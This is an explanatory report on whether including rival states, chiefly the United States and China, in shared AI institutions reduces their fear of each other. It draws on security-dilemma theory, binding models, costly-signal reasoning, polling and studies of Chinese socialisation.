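# Whether including rival states in shared AI institutions reduces their fear of each other

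## What does it mean to bring a rival into a shared institution, and how is fear of it measured?

Some scholars and officials hold that states fear a rival less once it belongs to the same organisation as they do. The usual example is West Germany, which joined its former enemies in European institutions after 1950. In AI, the claim mostly concerns the United States and China, the two leading powers. Each suspects the other of seeking an advantage that it could later turn into a weapon, and supporters of joint AI bodies favour them partly because they hope shared membership would ease this suspicion.

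### Threat perception and the security dilemma

Political scientists call this fear threat perception, meaning a government's or public's estimate of how able and how willing another state is to harm it. A state causes fear only if it seems both able and willing. British nuclear weapons could destroy Paris, but they cause no alarm there because hardly anyone in France thinks a British government would use them. An institution can limit what a rival is able to do, for example through a treaty that caps missile numbers. It may also change the estimate of what the rival wants, through regular contact between officials or a promise the rival would lose a lot by breaking.

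It also matters whose estimate of the AI race is used. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 36% of Americans believe China is further ahead in developing AI, 12% believe the United States is, and a third are unsure. President Donald Trump appears to believe the United States is ahead. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, argues that this confidence gives Trump more leeway to approve talks with Beijing.

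Fear can grow even when nobody intends any harm. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model to find flaws in the software of power grids and banks so that engineers can repair them. Finding a flaw is much of the work of exploiting it, and Chinese grids may run on some of the same software. Officials in Beijing can see that the model exists and works well, but not what the laboratory has told it to do. The prudent response is to build their own, which then alarms Washington. Accidents make it even harder to judge the other side's intentions. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if AI agents strayed into the other country's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under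 way.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing applies it to the United States and China in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). Xiao points to the lack of a binding treaty on AI and to each side's uncertainty about the other's aims. Washington defends its export controls on advanced technology as a matter of national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance.

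This reading is plausible, but it assumes that both governments are mainly trying to be safe. Many people in Washington and Beijing would dispute that about the other government. If one government does mean to dominate the other, the other is right to be afraid, and there is no misunderstanding to clear up.

### Inclusive and exclusive institutions

The standard terms for types of security institutions come from a 1999 chapter by the political scientists Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane, which appears in Keohane's *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). An inclusive institution exists to manage the threats its members may pose to each other. In an exclusive institution, members join together against, or without, an outside state. Duffield's *International Security Institutions* classifies arms control treaties and the United Nations as inclusive. It classifies as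 exclusive both alliances such as NATO and COCOM, the Cold War arrangement through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc.

Wallander and Keohane match exclusive and inclusive institutions to different dangers. In their terms, a state poses a threat when it has the means to do harm and its potential victims believe that it intends to. If either condition is missing, states may still face what they call a risk, and their main example is the security dilemma. They expect exclusive institutions to deal better with threats, because the members can combine their strength and show resolve, whereas an aggressor inside the organisation could use its procedures to delay or veto a response. They expect inclusive institutions to deal better with risks, because states in a security dilemma need information about each other, and an alliance that excludes the rival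 provides none to the pair most likely to fight. Close cooperation within two opposing camps may even make them more suspicious of each other.

So the argument for inclusion is strongest where the rivals are frightened and uncertain, and weakest where one of them has aggressive plans. A government deciding whether to admit a rival usually does not know which situation it is in. Wallander and Keohane present the idea that inclusion suits the first situation better than the second as a theoretical expectation, which they illustrate from history and do not claim to have tested.

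Real organisations also mix the types, and Wallander and Keohane call these hybrids. Their main example is NATO, whose members combined against the Soviet Union but also had to manage distrust among themselves, including French distrust of Germany. This makes it harder to draw lessons from Europe, because France and West Germany shared an outside enemy.

### How much membership demands

"Joining the same institution" can mean anything from attending a week of meetings to giving up control of a national industry. A four-step scale of depth, meaning how much an institution requires of its members, helps distinguish these cases.

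Talks are the shallowest step in bringing a rival into a shared institution. The Geneva Conference of 1954, on Korea and Indochina, included China, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, the Vietminh and (reluctantly) the United States. Wallander and Keohane grade institutions by how far members share expectations, how specific the rules are, and whether members have different jobs, and Geneva was low on all three. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is also at this step, as is their channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

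States can also share rules. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on how their warships and aircraft could behave near each other, without having to give up any ships. Duffield calls such rules operative, meaning that a state can be judged at any time on whether it is keeping them. Contingent rules, such as a promise to help the victim of an attack, apply only if some event occurs, so outsiders may wait decades to learn whether a government would honour one. A promise to answer the telephone after an AI accident is closer to a contingent rule.

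The third step is inspection, where members let outsiders check their activities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to which both the United States and China belong, sends inspectors into chemical plants in member states. The deepest step is pooled control, where members hand decisions about a resource to a common body. In 1952, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community took over powers that France, West Germany and four other states had held over their own coal and steel industries.

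Rivals tend to stay in institutions that demand little of them. Duffield reports a rational-choice explanation: as an agreement demands more, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying, and states are unwilling or unable to provide the enforcement needed to offset the difference. If that is right, frightened states are least likely to build the institutions most likely to yield real information about a rival.

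### Four ways to measure fear

Nobody can observe threat perception directly. Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spots.

Opinion polls are the easiest measure of fear to obtain. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans called China an enemy in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 28% in January 2026. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a study with Emory University, found that 61% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security in the summer of 2025 and 73% did in the following autumn and winter. The first figure comes from a smaller pilot wave, so part of the rise may not be real. Taken at face value, the two publics moved in opposite directions at roughly the same time.

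Such figures are fragile, for several reasons:

- **Wording.** When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 to name the country that posed the greatest threat to the United States, 42% named China, nine points more than called it an enemy that year.
- **News.** The share calling China an enemy dropped from 35% to 25% between January and March 2022. Relations with Beijing had hardly improved. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and that probably drew the attention of respondents elsewhere. China Focus' *New Chinese Public Opinion Survey* likewise recorded warmer Chinese views of the United States after the two governments announced a trade agreement on 12 May 2025.
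- **What people have just read.** CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by a Tsinghua research centre, gave groups of respondents different news reports before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average was about 41 with no text, 35 after negative reports and 50 after neutral ones.

Polling in China is also difficult because respondents live under an authoritarian government. In The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), Yawei Liu, an adviser at the Carter Center, describes the public as one that "we actually don't know much about". Questions about cooperation can't replace questions about fear. In the survey that found 73% seeing an American threat, 68% also thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation.

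Officials, rather than the public, decide whether to arm. The best source on how they see a rival is their private papers, including memoranda, minutes and intelligence estimates that they did not write for the rival to read. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied heavily on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts in person, and interpreted them in light of what they already believed. Intelligence services, which spend much of their effort counting the adversary's weapons, inferred its intentions from the count.

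A leader and the analysts in the same government can therefore fear a rival to different degrees. A treaty that cuts missiles might reassure the analysts but not the leader, while a friendly summit could do the reverse. The main drawback of private papers is that archives usually open only after decades, and never completely, so nobody outside government will soon read what American and Chinese officials wrote about each other in 2026.

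Military spending and war plans show what a government is prepared to do about its fears, which makes them harder to fake than speeches. They are also a demanding test of an institution. Sceptics cited by Duffield point out that the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow rarely obliged either side to change its planned forces. But budgets also depend on what a country can afford. Wallander and Keohane note that in the late 1940s Western Europe's economies were so damaged that substantial defence spending was nearly impossible. Those budgets would have badly understated European fear. War plans can overstate fear, because general staffs draw them up even for contingencies they think unlikely. In AI, export controls on chips might be a rough equivalent of a military budget, since they cost the exporting country sales, although commercial motives also influence them.

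The last measure is the frequency of armed disputes, meaning episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers favour it for statistical studies because such episodes leave a public record and can be counted for every pair of states over many decades. It is the most indirect of the four measures of fear, because two states may avoid conflict out of either trust or fear. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, never fought an open war with each other, but it would be odd to conclude that they were unafraid.

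A signature on a joint declaration belongs to none of these categories. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that human beings must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xiao regards as a valuable precedent. It may be one, but it is almost worthless as evidence about fear. Yarhi-Milo explains that a government can make a gesture that requires no sacrifice whether its plans are benign or hostile, so the gesture doesn't help an observer tell which kind of government he faces. Yarhi-Milo's findings do leave open the possibility that such gestures sway the leaders who take part in them. If that happened in 2024, the evidence would be in what American and Chinese officials wrote, spent and planned afterwards.

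### What would count as success

In this report, an institution succeeds if its members fear each other less than they would have without shared membership. Less fear is not always better, as Britain's dealings with Hitler show, and the definition does not depend on whether a rival deserves to be feared.

The effect of including a rival has to be judged against what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe, and a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead badly. The declaration by Xi and Biden, a sentence about nuclear command, fell between two Pew surveys, during which the share of Americans calling China an enemy dropped from 42% to 33%. American party politics looks like a better explanation for the drop than the declaration, because it was 14 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats, over months in which a Republican returned to the White House.

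Selection can make an institution look more or less effective than it is. States that already trust each other find it easier to form institutions, so calm among the members may be the reason the institution exists. Other institutions bring together the most dangerous pairs, and these can look like failures even when they reduce fear. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing members with similar states that stayed out, checking whether fear fell before or after a state joined, and searching officials' papers for the reasons they gave at the time. None of these methods is decisive. If the United States and China joined an AI body during a crisis over Taiwan, fear might well rise on all four measures, but the body would still have worked if fear rose less than it would have without it.

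## Can an institution hold back a rival that is growing stronger?

A government may believe that a rival has no hostile plans today and still fear it, because the rival is growing and nobody knows what it will want once it is stronger. The rival's diplomats may sincerely promise restraint, but by then their country will have the power to break that promise and may have a different government.

A state that is growing stronger has difficulty making others believe that it will keep its promises once it has more power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that mutual suspicion and the lack of a world government do not by themselves explain why states fight. War is expensive, so there may well be a settlement that both sides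 would prefer. A commitment problem can keep them from reaching that settlement even when both can see it.

Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive war, in the rush to strike first when doing so brings an advantage, and in disputes over something that will make its owner stronger in later disputes. Powell's example of such a prize is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A lead in AI could be another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

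### A worked example

A small example shows why promises fail and what an institution would have to supply. The numbers are only an illustration.

Two states divide a stake, such as a disputed province, today and again tomorrow. Holding all of it is worth 1 in each period. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, once, and the winner keeps the whole stake from then on. One state is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow.

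War today is worth 1.4 to the declining state (2 × 0.8 − 0.2). To avoid that war, the rising state offers the entire province today, which is worth 1. But tomorrow the declining state could expect only 0.1 from fighting (0.3 − 0.2), so the rising state can then hand over 0.1 and keep 0.9 without provoking a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can today.

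| Outcome | Worth to the declining state | Worth to the rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Peace, no guarantee for tomorrow | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Peace, with a guaranteed 0.4 tomorrow | 1.4 | 0.6 |

If the declining state could count on 0.4 tomorrow, peace would be worth 1.4 to it and it would no longer have a motive to attack. The rising state would get 0.6, which is less than it would like but three times what it gets from war. So a rising state may welcome a limit on its own future power, since without one it has to fight while it is still weak.

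Tomorrow, the rising state can have 0.6 by staying in the bargain or 0.9 by leaving it. Both sides can work this out in advance, so the guarantee is worthless unless leaving also makes the rising state lose more than 0.3.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, peace could be worth as much as 1.5 to it, and no guarantee would be necessary. A guarantee would also be unnecessary if war were ruinous. If each side lost 0.7 by fighting, attacking today would bring the declining state 0.9, less than the 1 it can have by keeping the province today. The motive for an all-out preventive war between nuclear powers should therefore be weak, though sabotage and other attacks that would harm the attacker less might still look worthwhile.

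The example also leaves out wars that the rising state starts. In the standard models, a rising state has good reason to wait because it will be stronger later. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. An institution that reassures the declining state does nothing to stop a rising state from attacking because it expects its own prospects to get worse.

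### What the institution has to contain

*European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2005) argues that states can limit what a strong or rising member of an institution does later, through the institution's rules and what the member would lose by leaving. This is called binding. Theorists of war have mostly assumed that only an outside enforcer could guarantee such limits.

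Their model resembles the example above, except that the payoffs run on forever. A rising state claims a share of some territory, and a coalition of its neighbours either accepts the claim or fights. The rising state's chance of winning goes up from p₁ to p₂. War costs the coalition c, and both sides value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. The coalition will fight a preventive war, even against a rising state that claims nothing at first, if

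δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In words, war comes when the expected growth in power is large, war is not too expensive and governments care about the future.

Suppose the two sides now create an institution. The coalition will accept it only if its share in each period is at least what it could expect from war today, which is 1 − p₁ − c(1 − δ). The rising state will stay only if its share is at least what it could extract later by threatening war, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ). These two demands add up to 1 + (p₂ − p₁), which exceeds the territory's value of 1 by exactly the shift in power, p₂ − p₁.

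Paying the rising state to stay could close the gap, but it might spend the money on weapons and frighten the coalition further. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier conclude that the rising state must instead lose at least as much by leaving as it gains from the shift in power. Running the institution also requires both sides to give up some freedom to decide, and in the model the rising state has to bear its own loss and compensate its neighbours for theirs.

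A bargain is easier to sustain later if the rising state makes generous concessions early. In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 needed a penalty of only 0.3 because the declining state got the whole province on the first day. If it got 0.7 on each of the two days instead, its total would still be 1.4, but the rising state would get only 0.3 on the second day, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.6.

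Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier conclude that a binding institution must keep voting power as it was at the time of the bargain, however much one member grows afterwards. They recommend unanimity for decisions that could change the balance between members, such as admitting new ones, and weighted majorities for routine business. One precedent is the Zollverein, the nineteenth-century German customs union, in which Prussia had half the population but only a quarter of the votes in the legislature (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2007, *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*).

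Frozen votes do little to restrain a strong member that can leave freely, so it must stand to lose something by leaving. Ideally, the rising state would deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if it left. States rarely trust anyone to hold such a deposit, but they can make themselves militarily dependent on each other. They could pool their forces, station battalions on each other's territory or divide arms production, with one country making the steel, another the tanks and a third the aircraft. A member that wanted to leave would first have to rebuild a complete army. The equivalent for AI is not obvious.

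Members may also stay to keep gains they would lose by leaving. Peace encourages investment across borders, and a larger market raises productivity. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier treat these gains as a supplement, because they appear only after the risk of war has fallen, and only in a growing economy. A state that left would also keep many benefits of membership. They doubt, for instance, that free trade binds members, because the remaining members could not credibly threaten to close their markets completely to a state that leaves.

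The most drastic option is to stop the balance from shifting by moving strategic resources from the fast-growing member to the others. If that member never becomes stronger, it has no new power to abuse, and how much it would lose by leaving hardly matters. But it is hard to decide which resources are strategic. In a modern economy they could include most of industry, and few governments would give up control of that much.

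Talks alone can't do any of this. Freezing votes requires a body that makes decisions, and the stronger measures require something close to pooled control of resources. A government that stops answering an incident channel loses a source of information. That information may be valuable, but the prospect of losing it probably wouldn't restrain a country that has just gained a decisive advantage.

Concern for reputation is unlikely to restrain a rival that is growing stronger. A state that breaks a trade agreement may find it harder to make the next one, and that risk is often enough to make it comply. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that the same pressure fails when a state's survival is at stake, because its government then cares much less about deals it might make years later.

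Binding is therefore supposed to reduce fear even if a government does not mean well, or if a worse one replaces it. A peaceful gesture is meant to show only that the current government means well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier give the example of Germany between the wars, where the Nazi regime succeeded the Weimar Republic. France could have learned little about Hitler from the signals of Weimar's leaders, however sincere they were.

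### Why frightened states might integrate first

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni predicts that integration is most likely among states caught in a security dilemma, because they have the most to gain from a credible limit on the strongest of them. Countries with stable, friendly relations don't need such a limit and can make do with a trade agreement.

Her security dilemma differs somewhat from John Herz's, which arises from uncertainty about the other side. In the binding model, both sides know each other's strength and aims, and the problem is that the rising state will take more once it can. Wallander and Keohane expected inclusive institutions to work best where no state has aggressive plans. If the binding model is right, it can also make sense to include an ambitious rival, provided it would lose enough by leaving.

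The prediction also seems to conflict with the explanation Duffield reported, that rivals tend to join only undemanding institutions because the temptation to cheat grows with the demands. I think both can be true, because fear makes states want a deep institution but also makes one harder to build. Which effect is stronger depends on the alternatives.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that binding becomes more attractive when war would be expensive, when allies from outside the region are unavailable or unreliable, and when an external threat makes a war among neighbours especially wasteful. In the 2005 model, binding is also less likely when the expected shift in power is large. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier use these conditions to explain why Europe did not integrate before 1914, when many people expected a war to be short and cheap and nationalism made any loss of sovereignty hard to accept.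 They are less sure why Europe did not integrate after the First World War, which had proved ruinous. France floated plans for integration before that war ended, but Britain and the United States dismissed them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier leave open why France gave up.

The evidence for the prediction is thin. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examines the Zollverein and the European Communities, and acknowledges choosing both because integration occurred there. Two successes can show that fear of a rising neighbour sometimes leads to integration, but not that it usually does, or that it does so more often than friendship does. Researchers would have to count the cases in which a neighbour rose and no union followed to establish either claim.

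### When the strongest state limits itself

In the binding model, the state that needs restraining is still weak. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) starts instead with a state that is already dominant, usually because it has just won a major war. That state can use its power to win every dispute, withdraw and leave the others to their quarrels, or try to build a lasting order. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and they will resist the order or stay out of it unless the leading state calms those fears. Ikenberry argues that it can do so through strategic restraint, which means accepting rules and joint institutions that limit how it uses its power.

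A dominant state gives up some advantages partly out of self-interest. It may not stay dominant, and by making concessions early it can establish lasting rules that suit it while it is still strong enough to shape them. In return, weaker states get protection from arbitrary treatment. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election can accept defeat because the winners cannot use one victory to take everything.

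Ikenberry expects larger inequalities of power to make such bargains easier, since the leading state has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier expect a large shift in power to make binding harder. These claims are compatible because the first concerns a wide but stable gap, while the second concerns a gap that is opening quickly. The US-China relationship fits neither account neatly, because each country fears the other's present strength as well as its future growth.

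Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, describe co-binding, in which states "tie one another down" through institutions that constrain all of them. This is closer to what a joint body of equals would need than an empire, which binds its members in only one direction. The paper's main example is NATO, whose members plan their forces together and share a military command, which makes it harder for any of them to leave or act alone.

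According to both works, democracies should do this better. Foreign governments can follow public debate in Washington and anticipate policy changes, and they can lobby officials, legislators and companies before a decision is final. Ikenberry calls these chances to be heard "voice opportunities". Deudney and Ikenberry add that power in the American system is spread across many offices, so outsiders can apply pressure in many places. Over time, the links between open societies multiply and become hard to undo. Rivals can observe and influence much less of what a closed government does, so they have less reason to believe that its commitments will last.

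Ikenberry's own cases give this argument mixed support. After 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly, Ikenberry argues, because undemocratic states could not commit themselves, with Tsar Alexander's erratic personal diplomacy as the clearest example. After 1945 the democracies built far more extensive institutions. But the leading Western powers were also democracies in 1919, and the United States never joined the League of Nations that its president had promoted. Ikenberry blames Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and a series of missed opportunities. That may be right, but the case also shows that a country with an open political system can still back out of an institution, even though other countries can see it doing so.

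The argument about democracies is discouraging for a body that includes China. Glaser (2019), a political scientist at George Washington University, observes that China is neither a democracy nor a member of the American alliances in Asia, which are now directed against it. Those alliances may reassure Japan about the United States, but they were never meant to reassure China.

### Could a strong state simply leave?

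Glaser's main objection is that a state powerful enough to need binding is also powerful enough to break free, and that no institution can stop it from using force when the stakes are high enough. Glaser thinks ordinary interests explain NATO's cohesion better than binding does, since its members faced a common threat.

This objection is weaker against the binding model than it seems, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier claim only that a strong member will stay if it would lose more than it gained by leaving, not that it is unable to leave. People keep contracts they could break for the same reason. Whether a strong member stays depends on how large the penalty is compared with the temptation, and whether the penalty still applies once the balance of power has changed.

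Glaser's point about high stakes does identify a weakness, because the penalty is usually fixed in advance while the stakes can change. Suppose the two states in the worked example had arranged a penalty of 0.35, which is enough to keep the rising state in. If tomorrow's province then turns out to be worth 2 instead of 1, the rising state gets 1.2 by staying or 1.6, before the penalty, by leaving. The 0.4 it gains by leaving exceeds the penalty, so the bargain collapses. An institution designed for foreseeable disputes may therefore fail in the crisis its members feared most.

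Real penalties for leaving are also hard to find. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier see few substantial ones in the European Union of 2005, apart from the common currency and investments that would lose much of their value outside it. A patient government can reduce even these by finding other suppliers or rebuilding its arms industry before it announces that it is leaving. But this takes time, and neighbours may notice while they can still respond. Glaser accepts that institutions can constrain a member in the short term because they are hard to replace, but expects that a sufficiently powerful state will eventually be able to revise them.

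## Can membership change what states believe about a rival's intentions?

Penalties for leaving an institution can restrain a strong member whatever its intentions. Many supporters of shared institutions also expect members to think better of each other's intentions. Membership might reveal that a rival was peaceful all along. Regular work alongside foreigners might change what the rival's officials want, or a seat among the leading states might remove a grievance. Even if the rival does change, other states have to notice before they fear it less.

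### What joining reveals

When a rival joins an organisation, its neighbours learn something about its intentions only if a hostile state would have been less likely to join. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much they should learn. It is simplest when written as odds:

odds after joining = odds before joining × (chance that a peaceful state joins ÷ chance that a hostile state joins)

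Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to be peaceful as hostile, and the rival then joins a discussion forum. Assume that peaceful states would join 90% of the time and hostile ones 80%, since attending meetings takes little effort and staying away looks bad. The odds that the rival is peaceful rise from 1:1 to 90:80, so the government should put the probability at 53%. If joining means admitting inspectors, and peaceful states would still join 90% of the time but hostile ones only 20%, the odds rise to 90:20, a probability of 82%.

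| What the rival does | Chance it is peaceful, if the estimate was 50% | If the estimate was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the forum | 53% | 11% |
| Stays out of the forum | 33% | 5% |
| Accepts inspection | 82% | 33% |
| Refuses inspection | 11% | 1% |

A government that starts out thinking its rival is very unlikely to be peaceful will remain suspicious even after the rival accepts inspection. Refusal is also evidence about a rival's intentions, though a peaceful state may have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets it needs for its own defence. If 40% of peaceful states and 20% of aggressive ones would let inspectors in, acceptance would raise a 50% estimate that the rival is peaceful to 67%, and refusal would lower it to 43%.

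Weak signals don't easily add up to a strong one. With these numbers, it would take thirteen independent signals as weak as joining the forum to match accepting inspection once. In practice they would not be independent, because a hostile government that can sit through one round of talks can usually sit through the next. The new AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing is much closer to the forum than to inspection.

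Political scientists call an act a costly signal if a peaceful state would do it but a hostile one would lose too much by doing the same. A lavish summit is expensive, but it costs a hostile host as much as a peaceful one, so guests cannot use it to judge the host's intentions. Accepting inspection is informative because a state with a secret weapons programme has far more to lose from it than a state without one.

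Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, builds a formal model of how two suspicious states could reassure each other by making concessions that the other might exploit. An untrustworthy state would rather exploit its partner than cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth less to it than to a trustworthy state. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The concession has to be large enough that a hostile state would not make it, but small enough that a peaceful state would.

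In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd applies the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. A state can therefore send a costly signal without joining an institution. But an institution can add a test with published terms that all members face repeatedly for as long as they stay.

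Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is some evidence that people respond to costly signals roughly as Kydd theorized. But the results may not carry over to governments, which could lose a war by trusting the wrong rival, while laboratory players risk very little.

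### Mearsheimer's objection

Realists, who hold that states compete for power because no authority stands above them, doubt that institutions can do much to reassure states. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that every state has some ability to attack others, that none can be certain what the others intend, and that intentions can change quickly. He concludes that a state that wants to survive will distrust its neighbours, rely on itself and try to become stronger than they are.

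Mearsheimer argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. The strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their share of it. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but describes it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credits the peace to the balance between the two superpowers. Rivals can still make deals, such as the Cold War arms control treaties, if the terms roughly match their relative strength. But such deals don't end the competition. Europe's great powers cooperated extensively in the forty years before they went to war in 1914.

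Much of this argument depends on the word "certain". No inspection regime could raise the estimate in the example to 100%, and a government whose country might not survive a mistake could find an 18% chance of a hostile rival intolerable. The estimate also goes out of date. If a peaceful government has a 5% chance each year of being replaced by a hostile one, and the reverse never happens, an estimate of 82% falls to 49% after ten years without new evidence. However, Mearsheimer also says that the level of fear varies across time and place, and he gives no strong reason why information from an institution could not contribute to that variation.

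Realists say that states plan for the worst because they lack reliable information about each other. Keohane and Martin (1995) reply in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that, if so, a body that supplies such information should matter a great deal to states, in security as well as in trade.

In the example above, suppose the government arms whenever it sees more than a 25% chance that its rival is hostile. Its initial estimate is 50%, so it arms. If the rival joins the forum, the estimate falls to 47% and the government still arms. If the rival accepts inspection, the estimate falls to 18% and the government can stop. Since 55% of rivals would accept inspection, offering it would prevent arming more than half the time, while the forum would never prevent it.

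Keohane and Martin also find a contradiction in Mearsheimer's treatment of NATO. He claims that institutions have no independent effect on what states do, but also that NATO, an institution, helped keep the peace. They argue that institutions make a difference in combination with power, but would not have prevented war under all conditions. They add that Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken, but both were expanding five years later.

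Defenders of international institutions ask why governments would spend money and reputation on bodies that change nothing. The realist John Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers find realism uncongenial and prefer a more hopeful theory. The political scientist John Ruggie points out that after the Second World War, American officials pursued institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, each time over realists' objections. This makes it harder to treat those institutions as merely a by-product of American power, although officials can sincerely believe in an institution that turns out to do little.

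Keohane and Martin make the stronger logical argument, but none of their evidence measures whether one rival revised its view of another's intentions. They cite research showing that rules on tanker equipment sharply reduced oil discharges at sea, that states cooperate more on economic sanctions when an international organisation is involved, and that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces steadier than theories based on power alone can explain. These findings are all about behaviour, and the NATO finding is about allies. Keohane and Martin also concede that researchers will rarely, if ever, see an institution change while everything else stays the same, and that institutions do not matter between two states with completely opposed interests.

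### Can regular contact change what officials want?

So far, the rival's aims have been fixed, and the institution has only helped other states discover them. Socialisation, a change in officials' beliefs or habits through regular work inside an institution, would alter the aims themselves. The main study of this is Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008), which covers China's part in international security bodies from 1980 to 2000. China is a demanding test because it was new to these bodies and had inherited a hard-headed view of power politics from the Mao era.

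Johnston distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy what other members do because they don't yet know how else to behave. In social influence, members cooperate to win approval or avoid embarrassment, without changing their minds. Persuasion changes what officials believe or value.

Mimicking fits China's early years at the Conference on Disarmament, the United Nations' negotiating body in Geneva. To take part, China had to submit papers and answer proposals as other delegations did, which required training specialists. Those specialists then had a professional interest in arms control, whatever their superiors thought of it.

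China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 is Johnston's best-known case of social influence. By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China 45, so a ban locked in China's disadvantage. Johnston argues that rewards and threats were not enough to explain China's cooperation, and that Beijing's wish to be seen as a responsible power helps explain it. That wish had limits, and in 1997 China refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

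Johnston's example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations set up in 1994 to discuss security with outside powers. The forum works by consensus and cannot punish anyone, so Chinese officials had little material reason to feign enthusiasm. At first, Chinese diplomats worried that other states would use it to gang up on China. Within a few years, some of the Foreign Ministry officials who dealt with the forum were describing security as something states could gain together, and in 1997 China co-hosted a meeting on military confidence-building.

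It is hard to tell how much of this was changed belief. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of Johnston's book, notes that the evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews with officials in China, the United States and Canada between 1996 and 2001. An official who tells a foreign academic that he has come to value cooperation may mean it, or he may care only about China's image. Johnston acknowledges that secrecy makes Chinese security policy difficult to study. In an earlier article, *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), he observed that other scholars had neglected socialisation partly because changes in what states want are hard to observe.

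The book makes a good case that membership changed China's behaviour, and a weaker one that it changed the minds of a small group of diplomats. There is little sign that it changed minds in the military or the top leadership. From 2013 China built artificial islands in disputed parts of the South China Sea, and later put weapons on some of them, while remaining a member of the forum. Even if membership had persuaded a few officials in one department, they may have had no say in that decision, or may have left by then.

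Olson also observes that Johnston pays no attention to how the other participants changed, which is a serious gap for anyone studying fear. If Chinese diplomats became more cooperative but officials in Manila, Tokyo and Washington did not notice, or attributed it to good manners, their estimate of Chinese intentions would not have changed. They might also have responded to the behaviour without caring about the motive. When China gave up nuclear testing, it accepted a real limit on its arsenal, whether it acted from conviction or vanity. The motive matters later, when the audience loses interest or the limit becomes harder to keep.

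The political scientist Robert Jervis makes a broader case for socialisation in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters with Henry Nau and Randall Schweller. He suggests that socialisation partly explains why Europeans fear each other less than they did. But he notes that François Mitterrand and Margaret Thatcher opposed German reunification after decades of cooperation, because people know that the future can break with the past. He also thinks powerful and insular states such as the United States resist socialisation better than most. If he is right, socialisation may have less effect on the two states that matter most for AI, because they are also the strongest.

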